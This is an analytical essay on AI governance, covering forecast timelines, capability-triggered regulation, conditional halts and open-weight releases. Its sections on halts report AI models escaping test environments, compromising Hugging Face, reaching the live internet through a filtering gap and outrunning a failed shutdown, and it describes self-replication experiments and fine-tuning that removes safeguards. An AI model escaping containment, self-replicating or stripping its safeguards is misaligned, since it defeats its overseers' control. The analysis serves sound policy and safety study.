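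Elsewhere in the same chapter, Bengio and colleagues do give dated forecasts. Experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would score 75% on a set of difficult mathematics problems by 2030. In a pilot study, forecasters who specialise in AI gave a 20% chance that AI would make six years' worth of progress in two within the next few years, and superforecasters gave 8%. Bengio and colleagues also write that if recent trends in software engineering hold, AI systems could by 2030 complete tasks that take people several days.

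The chapter gives a year and a probability for a mathematics score, but nothing similar for the ability to help someone make a pathogen. It suggests this is because projections outside software engineering are scarce.

### Months for some harms

The Singapore text changed more between editions. The 2025 edition's passage on loss of control described expert opinion about the next several years. The 2026 edition reports that scientists broadly expect hacking abilities like those of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to spread and cause disruption "within months". It also states that a major AI-enabled biological attack may be possible "within months or years", and that government preparations against AI-enabled terrorism may be particularly crucial in the coming months.

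The cyber statement is firmer than the biological one. Anyone could check it in early 2027, although they would first have to decide how much trouble counts as disruption. The biological statement is hedged with "may be possible" and "or years", so a decade without an attack would not disprove it. It is still useful to a health ministry, because it shows that the contributors don't think it safe to assume there are years left to prepare.

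For human-level AI and loss of control, the 2026 contributors give no such range. They come close when they call highly autonomous, goal-directed systems "an imminent concern". They also discuss an "intelligence explosion", in which AI speeds up its own development until society can't manage the result, but they list how imminent it is as a research topic.

The text gives timelines in months for some dangers and none for others. It states no rule for this, but the difference seems to depend on whether a model with the dangerous ability already exists. For cyberattacks, one does, and the open question is how soon other models will match it. The contributors estimate that open-weight models trail the frontier by 3 to 12 months, so adding that lag to the known model's release date gives a timeline in months. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so there is no release date to count from.

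The documents directly support two other explanations. The first is ignorance. Bengio and colleagues say in *Science* that they don't know how long the missing capabilities will take to develop, and in the International Report that researchers can't reliably predict when specific capabilities will emerge. The second is disagreement in the field, which both texts mention, though neither says that its own contributors disagreed about dates. Fear of looking foolish later may also have played a part, but nothing in the texts shows it.

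Bengio and colleagues also have a different kind of reason for not giving firm dates in their *Science* paper. They propose policies that are triggered by milestones and are meant to work without a date.

### Triggers instead of dates

Under the proposal, a government writes strict requirements now and ties each to a capability milestone. Testers measure new frontier models as they appear. Once a model reaches a milestone, the matching requirement takes effect without another vote.

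Tying a law to capabilities instead of dates is politically attractive because someone who expects very powerful AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2060 can both support it. The second person believes it won't take effect for decades and will impose almost no burden until then. A fixed date lacks this appeal, because licensing that began in January 2029 whatever happened would burden harmless systems in the OECD's first scenario and might come too late in the fourth. Bengio and colleagues similarly think safety cases are politically viable despite such disagreement, because a developer can more easily show that a system is safe when it can't do much.

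But a requirement that takes effect automatically saves only the time that a legislature would have spent. Someone still has to hire inspectors, secure the model's weights against theft and build defences, and AI keeps improving while they do it. The trigger therefore has to sit some way below the dangerous level. (Who should set these levels, and how, is a separate problem.)

### How far below the danger?

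Suppose capability doubles every *d* months and a full response takes *L* months. If a model reaches the trigger level *T* today, the best model will be at *T* × 2^(*L*/*d*) when the response is complete. To keep that below the dangerous level *D*, the trigger must be below *D* ÷ 2^(*L*/*d*).

If a response takes 24 months and capability doubles every 7 months, capability will double about 3.4 times before the response is complete, so the trigger must be set at about one-eleventh of the dangerous level. If capability doubles every 4 months, it will double six times, and the trigger must be set at 1/64 of that level.

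METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long a skilled person would need for them. Bengio and colleagues report that the horizon for 80% success doubled roughly every seven months over six years. The pace has since picked up. According to ryan_greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the doubling time on METR's tasks was about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in the first part of 2025. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), two members of the group cut their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months.

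Progress may be faster still at the frontier. METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The estimate uses a different index, so applying it to time horizons is only a rough guess. If it did apply, a doubling time of six months, about the figure for 2024, would fall to three.

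| Response time | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 12 months | 3.3 | 8 | 16 |
| 24 months | 11 | 64 | 256 |

Halving the response time reduces the factor to its square root. With a four-month doubling time, a government that can respond in one year instead of two can set its trigger eight times higher, so that far fewer harmless systems set it off. This is a good argument for another request in the *Science* paper, that governments build institutions able to act fast.

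Suppose the dangerous level is a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, at 80% success. This is an arbitrary choice, since nobody has shown that danger begins there. The trigger for a response that takes two years would then be 15.5 hours if horizons double every seven months, or 2.6 hours if they double every four. The best measured horizon was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. From there, a model would reach the trigger around April 2028 on the slower trend and would have reached it in late July 2026 on the faster one.

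Milestones still require forecasting how fast AI will improve during the next *L* months. This is easier than forecasting when dangerous AI will arrive, because the recent pace can be measured and a law could recalculate its triggers every quarter. But a trigger based on last year's pace will be too high if progress speeds up.

The formula also assumes smooth growth, but some abilities improve suddenly. Bengio and colleagues cite adding large numbers, where models improved sharply once prompted to work step by step. The 2026 Singapore contributors report that new cyber capabilities abruptly raised the number of vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000%. That is over an elevenfold increase, as much growth as the seven-month trend would produce over the entire two-year margin. A count of vulnerabilities isn't a time horizon, but a jump of that size in the relevant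 ability would leave no time to respond.

Time horizons are a limited measure because they are based on software tasks and are of little use for judging capabilities in biology. Bengio and colleagues point out that the test tasks lack complications of real work, such as incomplete information or the need to coordinate with others, so the results may overstate progress. They add that an 80% success rate is probably too low for many professional uses. An attacker who can try again after each failure may need a much lower rate.

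The tests themselves also introduce error. In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues explain that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous capability but can't reliably rule one out, so they ask for large safety margins. If a test understates a model's ability by half, the factor of 64 becomes 128. The problem seems to be growing. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure.

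A low trigger also makes political agreement harder to reach. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2060 will accept a law that doesn't yet apply to anything, but a trigger set 64 times below the dangerous level may cover systems already on the market. Milestones attract less agreement when progress is fast than when it is slow, even though early warning matters most when progress is fast.

### Forecasters who publish dates

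Some groups do name years. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) describe a detailed scenario in which AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence within 2027. They considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, although their median estimates were somewhat later.

The predictions in AI 2027 had dates, so they could be graded. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later raised that figure to about 75%. At 65%, the events the scenario places in 2027 would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. In the spring update, Kokotajlo's median date for an AI that a company would value more than all its human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had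 barely changed their dates and felt somewhat more confident in them.

Less than three months later, they changed their forecasts substantially. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, barring a substantial deliberate slowdown. They mean an AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. Until then, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They now also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

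METR's assessment of Anthropic was the main reason Lifland and colleagues revised their estimates. They calculated that it implied AI itself was making progress 1.7 times as fast, and their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Their new estimates for when the superhuman researcher would arrive still depended on the method. One version of their model gave a median of February 2027, while simpler extrapolations ranged from July 2027 to mid-2028. They published quickly and warned that the modelling might contain errors, but thought these were very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

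Croxton (2026) reports in *'I was seriously wrong'* that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028.

Changes of this size can reverse a decision. On 10 November 2026, there was just enough time to complete a 24-month response before the start of 2029, which was nearly 26 months away, but not before the end of 2027, which was less than 14 months away.

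This supports the case for scientific bodies avoiding dates. The forecasters had thought hard about the question for years, felt more confident in August, and were badly surprised by November. A committee of a hundred people takes longer than that to agree on a draft, so any single year it gave could be out of date before the report came out. The evidence that changed the forecasters' views also came largely from one company.

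The case against dates is weaker than it looks, though. We know the size of these errors only because the forecasters published predictions that could be wrong. The *Science* range needed no revision in 2026 and would have needed none if progress had stopped, so a reader would have learned nothing by checking it again after METR's assessment.

Readers who are given no dates still have their own expectations, which are not neutral. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. The record for 2025 alone is more mixed. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that forecasters expected a score of 88% on a well-known coding benchmark,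 where the result was 81%, but underestimated progress on a test of hacking skills.

If scientists give no date, people may well plan around one that is ten years too late. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median member of the public expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks, at 80% success, by 2037. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster 2028. If the length of software tasks AI can manage kept doubling every seven months from 1.5 hours, it would pass eight hours in September 2027.

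The revisions are a reason not to print a single year in an annual report. A consensus document could instead publish a spread of dates, as with probabilities of catastrophe, and update it more often than the rest of the text. It could also forecast milestones well short of dangerous capabilities. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives Anthropic some credit for predicting powerful AI by early 2027, though it puts the chance at only about 6%. It also criticizes the company for making no intermediate predictions that people could check.

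The institute's survey contains a prediction of this kind. In spring 2026, the median expert expected the 80% horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The horizon was 1.5 hours in April, so both figures imply a doubling time of about seven months. If the horizon turns out to be much longer, the experts will know they assumed too slow a pace, and a legislator will know that a trigger based on the same assumption is too high.

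## No call for a pause, but a conditional power to halt

A well-placed trigger determines only when a measure takes effect. A legislator also has to choose the measure, and the most drastic one is to stop development. None of the four documents calls for stopping now. Scope rules explain this in three of them, but not in the *Science* paper, which discusses halting AI development only under a condition.

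### The halt clause

The passage concerns "exceptionally capable future AI systems", such as autonomous systems that could get around human control. Bengio and colleagues write that governments "must be prepared to" license the development of these systems, restrict their autonomy in important social roles, halt their development and deployment "in response to worrying capabilities", require access controls, and demand security that can withstand hackers working for a state. These measures would last "until adequate protections are ready". Bengio and colleagues add that governments should build the capacities for them now.

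The two sentences differ in strength. Building the capacity is a firm commitment, because a reader can check whether a regulator has the legal authority to stop a training run, knows where such runs take place and employs people who can judge the evidence. The halt is conditional, and even when the condition is met, the wording doesn't quite oblige anyone to act. A government could build all of this capacity, find a worrying capability, let development continue, and still claim that it had been prepared to halt.

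Bengio and colleagues don't say which capabilities are worrying. The closest they come is a list, earlier in the paper, of abilities that outside auditors should look for: replicating without human help, persuading people on a large scale, breaking into computer systems, developing weapons, and making pandemic pathogens widely accessible. But that list is for audits, and they set no threshold for any of the abilities. A crude password-guessing program can break into some computer systems, so a regulator would need to know how much hacking ability is too much.

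The clause is also vague about who decides. "Governments" might mean a regulator, a minister or a court, and one country's government can stop only the developers within its reach. The paper calls for national institutions to be able to arrange international agreements, but it describes no procedure for a joint halt.

The paper's passage on safety cases suggests that a halt could last until a developer has made a safety case that the regulator accepts. This is a natural reading, but the paper doesn't connect safety cases to the power to halt, and it leaves governments to set the limits of acceptable risk.

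The paper's discussion of technical research contains a second conditional statement. It argues that without breakthroughs in safety, developers must either risk building unsafe systems or fall behind competitors who accept more risk. If safety stays too difficult, "extreme governance measures would be needed" to stop competition and overconfidence from driving people to cut corners. The paper doesn't describe these measures. The phrase could cover a long international ban or a state takeover of the leading laboratories. The paper also doesn't specify how many years of failed research would show that safety had stayed too difficult.

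Bengio and colleagues ask the major companies to publish detailed if-then commitments "promptly", before regulation is complete, and to let independent experts scrutinise them. Regulators would then use the best ones to help set standards for every company. Anyone can check whether a company has published these commitments and how detailed they are. But a company could satisfy the request without promising to halt, because Bengio and colleagues don't say that a halt must be among the measures.

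Some co-authors went further in their own statements. In the University of Oxford press release *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, Stuart Russell describes the paper as calling for "strict regulation by governments, not voluntary codes of conduct written by industry". The paper is less firm, since it asks industry for voluntary commitments as a stopgap. Russell also says that increasing the capabilities of advanced systems "before we understand how to make them safe is utterly reckless". Taken literally, this is an argument for stopping now, because he and his co-authors had just written that the necessary safety methods still needed breakthroughs.

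Two other co-authors emphasize different measures in the same release. Sheila McIlraith wants countries to make agreements that restrict the development and use of AI, as they have for nuclear and biological weapons. Frank Hutter says that "we need more research on AI, not less", with the effort redirected towards safety. The three positions don't strictly contradict one another, but a conditional clause would probably attract all three signatures more readily than a call for a pause.

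### Thresholds as a research topic

In the 2025 Singapore text, Tegmark and colleagues list "technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds" among what researchers still need to develop. Their example is a system that could substantially help malicious users carry out cyberattacks, which "may be considered an unacceptable risk". They don't say who would make that judgment or what should happen next. They think rival companies and governments could gain from sharing their thresholds, as competing aircraft makers do from sharing safety information.

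Red lines appear more often in the 2026 edition. Casper and Mindermann ask for practical thresholds for unacceptable biological risk, and for clear red lines on loss of control and on AI that speeds up its own development. Agreed thresholds are among the few needs they find in every policy area. The wording is also slightly firmer, changing from "useful markers for further intervention" in 2025 to thresholds that "serve as early warnings or red lines" in 2026. Neither edition sets a level for any of these thresholds.

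Part of this is a research problem. To draw a line on biological weapons, for instance, someone has to measure how much a model helps a novice, usually by comparing people who have the model with people who don't. But how much extra pandemic risk a government's citizens should bear is a political judgement, so a legislator who waits for researchers to set the red line may be waiting for something that research alone can't provide.

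The 2026 contributors take a cautious position on competition. They write in the conclusion that treating AI as an adversarial race between powers is not in the interest of any nation's population, and that racing to build powerful AI "may be against the shared interests" of people, businesses and countries "if it involves cutting corners on risk management". A government that believes it is racing carefully could accept both statements without changing what it does. Two months later, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was blunter. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he called racing forward at all costs absurd for anyone who has grasped the stakes. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki hopes the industry slows down.

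The mix of contributors helps to explain the caution. In 2025 they included staff of the leading AI companies, as well as the head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a member of ControlAI, two organisations that campaign to stop the most dangerous AI development. All of them could agree that thresholds need study, because agreeing to that doesn't commit them to stopping or continuing development.

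### Texts that ask for a stop

Many of the same scientists have signed more definite texts. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark co-founded, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, immediately and for at least six months. It asked laboratories and outside experts to use the time to write shared safety protocols, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories didn't act quickly. The demand was specific enough for anyone to check whether it had been met, and by that autumn the leading laboratories had announced no such pause. Bengio, Russell, Harari and Tegmark signed the letter, but Hinton, who still worked at Google, did not.

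The same institute organised the *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Its signatories, among them Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Harari, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, AI that would outperform people at essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until there was strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development could proceed safely and controllably. Russell commented that this wasn't a ban or moratorium in the usual sense, only a requirement for adequate safety measures. His comment shows how close a prohibition with an exit condition comes to the halt clause. The main difference is that the prohibition applies at once, while the halt applies only after someone finds a worrying capability.

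Other texts set limits on what AI may do. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior Chinese and Western scientists. In Beijing in March 2024, two months before the *Science* paper, participants including Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Yao agreed on red lines for AI. Under these red lines, no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. Nor should any system seek undue power, give substantial help with weapons of mass destruction, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its developers about whether it could do these things.

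The first of these lines is definite enough to test. Casper and Mindermann cite 2026 experiments in which language models hacked into computers and replicated themselves autonomously. They treat this as early evidence about one component of loss of control and stress that current systems can't cause full loss of control. But on a literal reading, models have crossed the line in the laboratory. The scientists in Beijing had not said what should happen to a developer whose model crossed it, and no automatic consequence followed.

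The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 added a deadline, urging governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust means of enforcement, by the end of 2026. Its signatories again included Bengio, Hinton, Russell and Harari. It left governments to choose the lines. As of 5 December 2026, governments had reached no such agreement.

Researchers at campaigning organisations have worked out what a stop would involve. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) proposes a worldwide cap of 10^24 arithmetic operations for training any model, roughly the scale of the original ChatGPT. Only a single international project could exceed it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), written for MIRI, proposes that countries first build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means of stopping dangerous AI work everywhere. They would later use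 it for a worldwide halt, which might last decades.

| Text | What would stop | When it would start | What would end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Immediately | At least six months of work on safety protocols |
| Bengio and colleagues | Exceptionally capable future systems | When governments respond to worrying capabilities | "Adequate protections" |
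| Barnett and Scher | Frontier AI worldwide | When there is enough political will | Justified confidence that work can resume without catastrophic risk |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Immediately | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |

At least three of the *Science* paper's 25 authors, Bengio, Russell and Harari, had signed a call for an immediate pause 14 months earlier. The rest may have agreed or disagreed with it, since people decline to sign open letters for many reasons. Someone who wanted a six-month pause in 2023 may also have wanted something else by May 2024. But the paper covered policy, so leaving out a pause was a choice. Either the authors could not agree on one, or those who had wanted it came to think a conditional power to halt was more useful.

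### Condition or immediate pause

Bengio and colleagues give several reasons for making strict measures conditional. They think AI could help cure diseases, raise living standards and protect ecosystems if it is managed carefully and shared fairly. They want regulators to focus on the few most powerful systems and leave small, predictable models and low-risk academic research alone. Like milestone triggers, a condition also lets people who disagree about the pace of AI support the same law.

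Defence is another reason to keep building. In the passage Willison quotes, Pachocki argues that people will need powerful, well-behaved AI to secure infrastructure and protect against rogue agents. A general pause would delay that work, while attackers kept any models they already had. Barnett and Scher, who support a halt, acknowledge that it would be difficult to implement, would delay the benefits of AI and is not a complete strategy.

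Opponents of the conditional approach think that it gets the burden of proof backwards. Miotti directs this argument at the voluntary if-then policies that companies began to publish in 2023. Under such a policy, work continues until a test shows that a model is already dangerous, while in other high-risk industries a company must first show that its plans are safe. He makes four further objections:

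- No outsider enforces the policy, and a company may drop it if it thinks a rival is being reckless.
- Nobody yet has the safeguards that the most advanced systems would need.
- A company that finds a dangerous capability doesn't have to say in advance what it will do.
- The tests work only if someone has listed every dangerous capability and every scenario, and no such list exists.

A halt written into law would answer the objection about enforcement, and a well-drafted one would also answer the one about unspecified responses. Missing safeguards might even count in favour of a halt, because it would last until they existed. The weakness of the tests is harder to overcome, since missing one dangerous model may be enough to cause irreversible harm. If a test correctly identifies a dangerous model four times out of five, and the results are independent, the chance of catching all of five dangerous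 models is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

One remedy is to reverse the condition, so that development stops unless the developer shows that the system is safe. The safety cases that Bengio and colleagues favour work in much this way. But tests still can't reliably rule out dangerous capabilities, as Casper and Mindermann confirm, so hardly any frontier developer could prove that a model lacked them. If regulators demanded such proof, the conditional halt would work much like an immediate pause on the most capable systems.

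Developers can avoid a halt by making a safety case based on containment, without proving that the model lacks a dangerous capability. For example, a model that can write malicious code may still be safe enough if it can't reach the internet and a reliable monitor checks what it does. How much a conditional halt restricts developers therefore depends on what evidence of control the regulator accepts, which the halt clause doesn't specify.

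Barnett and Scher nearly agree with the *Science* paper on what to do first. They argue that even people who see no need for a halt should want humanity to be able to stop AI development if it decides to, and the paper's halt clause also asks governments to build that capacity in advance. But unlike the paper, Barnett and Scher say outright that they expect to need it, because they consider every other path unacceptably dangerous.

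### When companies met their own conditions

Events since 2025 have tested the conditional approach, mostly in the form of if-then commitments. Casper and Mindermann report that multiple developers can no longer rule out a "high" risk that their models would help someone misuse biology, and that some say the same about cyberattacks. For cyberattacks, "high" means that a model could automate a whole operation or find and exploit vulnerabilities that matter in practice. The companies made these judgements themselves and responded by adding safeguards rather than halting. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic couldn't rule out that its new model had reached the relevant biological threshold, so it released the model with stricter safeguards.

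These safeguards matter to the halt clause because it applies until "adequate protections" are ready. The 2026 Singapore text says in its executive summary that models have overtaken PhD-level experts on some biological and chemical benchmarks, and that people can consistently get around the safeguards. That sounds much like a worrying capability without adequate protection. Seven of the 14 members of the steering committee (Bengio, Maharaj, Russell, Song, Xue, Yao and Zhang) had signed the halt clause in 2024, as had Mindermann, one of the lead writers. Yet the text neither suggests that governments should now use the power to halt nor discusses whether the clause's condition holds.

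The decision to leave out policy explains this. The signatories might also say that they meant future systems that could escape human control, and that today's models cannot do so. Both explanations are reasonable, but a minister who adopted the clause in 2024 would still not know whether the signatories think she should have acted by 2026.

Casper and Mindermann also mention, in a single sentence and without judgement, that some companies have revised their safety frameworks after crossing a threshold in them or when regulations took effect. A revision can tighten the rules as well as loosen them, and a company that learns something new about its models should presumably use it. But if a company can rewrite a promise just as it starts to bind, nobody can later say whether the company kept it.

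OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 shows how complicated a conditional halt can get. Its Preparedness Framework sorts dangerous capabilities into levels, the highest being "Critical". Under the April 2025 version, the company had to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified suitable safeguards. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their sealed environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra, a model in development, might have Critical hacking abilities. It said that it "cannot rule out" that level, according to an article on the website of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu.

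OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI immediately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. On 18 August, its largest planned training run and much of the other work on Astra were still on hold, though some Astra training continued in environments that met new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced the same day that it was rewriting the framework.

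This gives some support to conditional halts. OpenAI stopped valuable work over a capability that it had not conclusively established, and Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a laboratory slowing a model over cyber concerns. But OpenAI itself decided that the condition held, how much to stop, and when to start again. It also accepted real burdens, including monitoring that uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it watches.

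The September pause had a different kind of trigger. On 20 September, an AI agent in a training run was supposed to search a stored copy of the web but found a gap in the filtering and reached a public chatbot on the live internet. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's explanation that its safety case had assumed both that the model couldn't reach the internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The company stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It said it would resume only after confirming that it had closed the gap and further testing the system with simulated attacks. The pause ended on 1 October.

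OpenAI stopped because an assumption about containment had failed and its argument for safety no longer held. Nobody had found a new capability above a threshold, so a law that allowed a halt only "in response to worrying capabilities" might have missed this case. The safety cases that Bengio and colleagues want would have covered it, since they consist of claims that evidence can prove false. OpenAI also gave a more precise condition for restarting than the halt clause's "adequate protections", though OpenAI itself still judged whether it had met that condition.

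Stopping turned out to be hard in practice. Under the August procedure, staff should receive an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting suspicious activity, and they then have 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm or pause the run, which allows about an hour in total. In September the alert came after 15 minutes, but Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. The episode took nearly three times as long as the procedure allowed. Miotti had proposed regular drills in which regulators practise an emergency stop and time how long it takes. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, a central system could cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, though a person still had to give that order.

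One company's trigger also did not bind any other company. Anthropic said in August that its guardrails prevented behaviour that might call for such a pause. Fortune (2026) describes one guardrail that automatically blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic may have been right about its own models, but no outside body was responsible for comparing the two companies' evidence and deciding whether both should stop. The leading developers signed a joint letter about "pacing" the frontier, though Axios observed that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

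OpenAI has since moved towards reversing the burden of proof. On 28 September, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It called full safety cases an aspiration, because such arguments are harder to make about AI than about aircraft or nuclear plants. That month, the company also promised to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

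OpenAI's latest proposal comes closer to what the *Science* paper called for. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), developers would agree on thresholds and show at each one that they have adequate safeguards before going further. The company argues that the rules need to apply to several labs at once, because a lab that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. It wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but it does not specify where the threshold should be or how a developer would pass. US lawmakers are considering a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act, more than two years after Bengio and colleagues told governments to build the power to halt "now".

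## No verdict on releasing model weights

A government with the power to halt AI development can stop a company's next training run, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, so legislators also have to decide whether developers may publish the weights of their strongest models. None of the four documents gives a general rule, although the later ones discuss the subject at length and one comes close to stating one.

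### From omission to three cases

In *Science*, Bengio and colleagues never mention open release, even though policy was within their scope. Their halt clause, however, mentions access controls and security against state hackers, which a developer can't provide once every state can download its weights. They also ask for light rules on small, predictable models. Together, these requests imply that the most dangerous models should stay closed until protections are adequate and that small ones can circulate freely. Bengio and colleagues don't draw that conclusion, and they don't discuss the models in between, which include most of today's strongest open ones.

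The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* treats open weights as a research problem. It says that an open model has to resist changes to its weights as well as harmful prompts, and that people could often undo the best available protections with "only dozens of steps" of further training. It recommends more research on protections but gives no advice to a developer who has a capable model now and can't make its safeguards last.

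In the 2026 edition, Casper and Mindermann are more direct about the danger. They write that once a developer releases weights, the risks spread "internationally and irreversibly", and that the safeguards are relatively easy to remove. They also warn that some developers are "on the cusp of releasing" open models about as capable in biology as the closed models whose makers can no longer rule out a high risk of misuse. But they don't say whether those developers should release them.

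Casper and Mindermann describe three cases. Some models might enable serious misuse if released openly, even with safeguards. Others might hold back open science or concentrate a lot of power if kept closed, and others might pose major risks either way. They name no model as an example of any case and give no test for telling the cases apart. The cases can also overlap. Criminals could use a model that is very good at hacking if anyone can download it, but keeping it closed could give its owner an alarming advantage. Legislators most need advice about a model like this, but the passage rates only as a description without a verdict on the four-step scale.

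The International Report has the longest discussion. Bengio and colleagues set out seven levels of access, from models that outsiders can't use at all to models published with their weights, code and training data. They write that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker tolerates. They also write that anyone planning to publish a model's weights should first evaluate the risks to prevent a catastrophe, and should do extra testing because bad actors can retrain the model.

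This is a recommendation, although the report says it makes no specific policy recommendations. It is also a commitment, since an outsider with access to the developer's records could check whether the tests took place. But it covers only the procedure, so a developer that tested its model, found a dangerous ability and published the weights anyway would have complied.

### Why safeguards come off

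A company that runs a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for suspicious customers. When someone downloads the weights and runs the model on their own computer, the model keeps its trained refusals but no longer has the company's filters or monitoring.

A modest amount of further training, known as fine-tuning, can undo those refusals, because training a model to refuse mostly changes what it does with its knowledge and leaves the knowledge in place. Some methods try to make a model "unlearn" a subject after training, but Casper and Mindermann report that the best of these withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. Some open models don't refuse even before fine-tuning. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a test by the nonprofit SaferAI in which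 GLM-5.2, a leading Chinese open model, refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given.

Closed models are also far from secure. Casper and Mindermann cite a competition in which people found over 60,000 successful attacks on the safeguards of 19 AI systems in commercial use. But a company can repair a model it hosts for all its users at once, while the publisher of an open model can only offer a new version and hope that people switch.

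A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, or fragments of text. They used a keyword list to flag documents that might contain dual-use biology. The stricter version of the filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, a small language model reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

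They then asked the models questions about biology that is harmless in itself but related to biological weapons. On the harder question format, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge was no worse than that of an unfiltered model. The researchers next tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, using up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best protections added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text had no effect on the filtered models, but it quickly disabled one of the protections added after training, so an honest customer could remove that kind of safeguard by accident.

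Filtering has limits, most of which O'Brien and colleagues point out. A filtered model can still use dangerous information if someone puts it in the prompt. Adding another safeguard blocked this, but nothing they tried worked against someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. They note that a person who can find the text could also read it themselves. They also tested an idea from the 2025 Singapore text, teaching models false information about dangerous subjects, but found no convincing benefit, and it sometimes raised the models' scores.

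The models were small, and 10,000 steps is not much for a determined attacker. O'Brien and colleagues think good training material may be the attacker's main obstacle, because the harmless dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make. They suspect filtering works for precise facts but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Casper and Mindermann call data curation the state of the art, based partly on a study on which Casper was joint first author. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows which capabilities it works for.

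### How long closed models stay ahead

If a dangerous ability appears first in a closed model, the world has time to prepare until a similar open model arrives. Estimates of that lag depend on the measure used. The research group Epoch AI put the average at three months in October 2025, based on its general index of capabilities. In May 2026, it put the average since January at four months. For hacking, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a longer lag of six to seven months as of 16 October 2026.

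Public test scores may understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on tests with secret questions. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to tests they can see.

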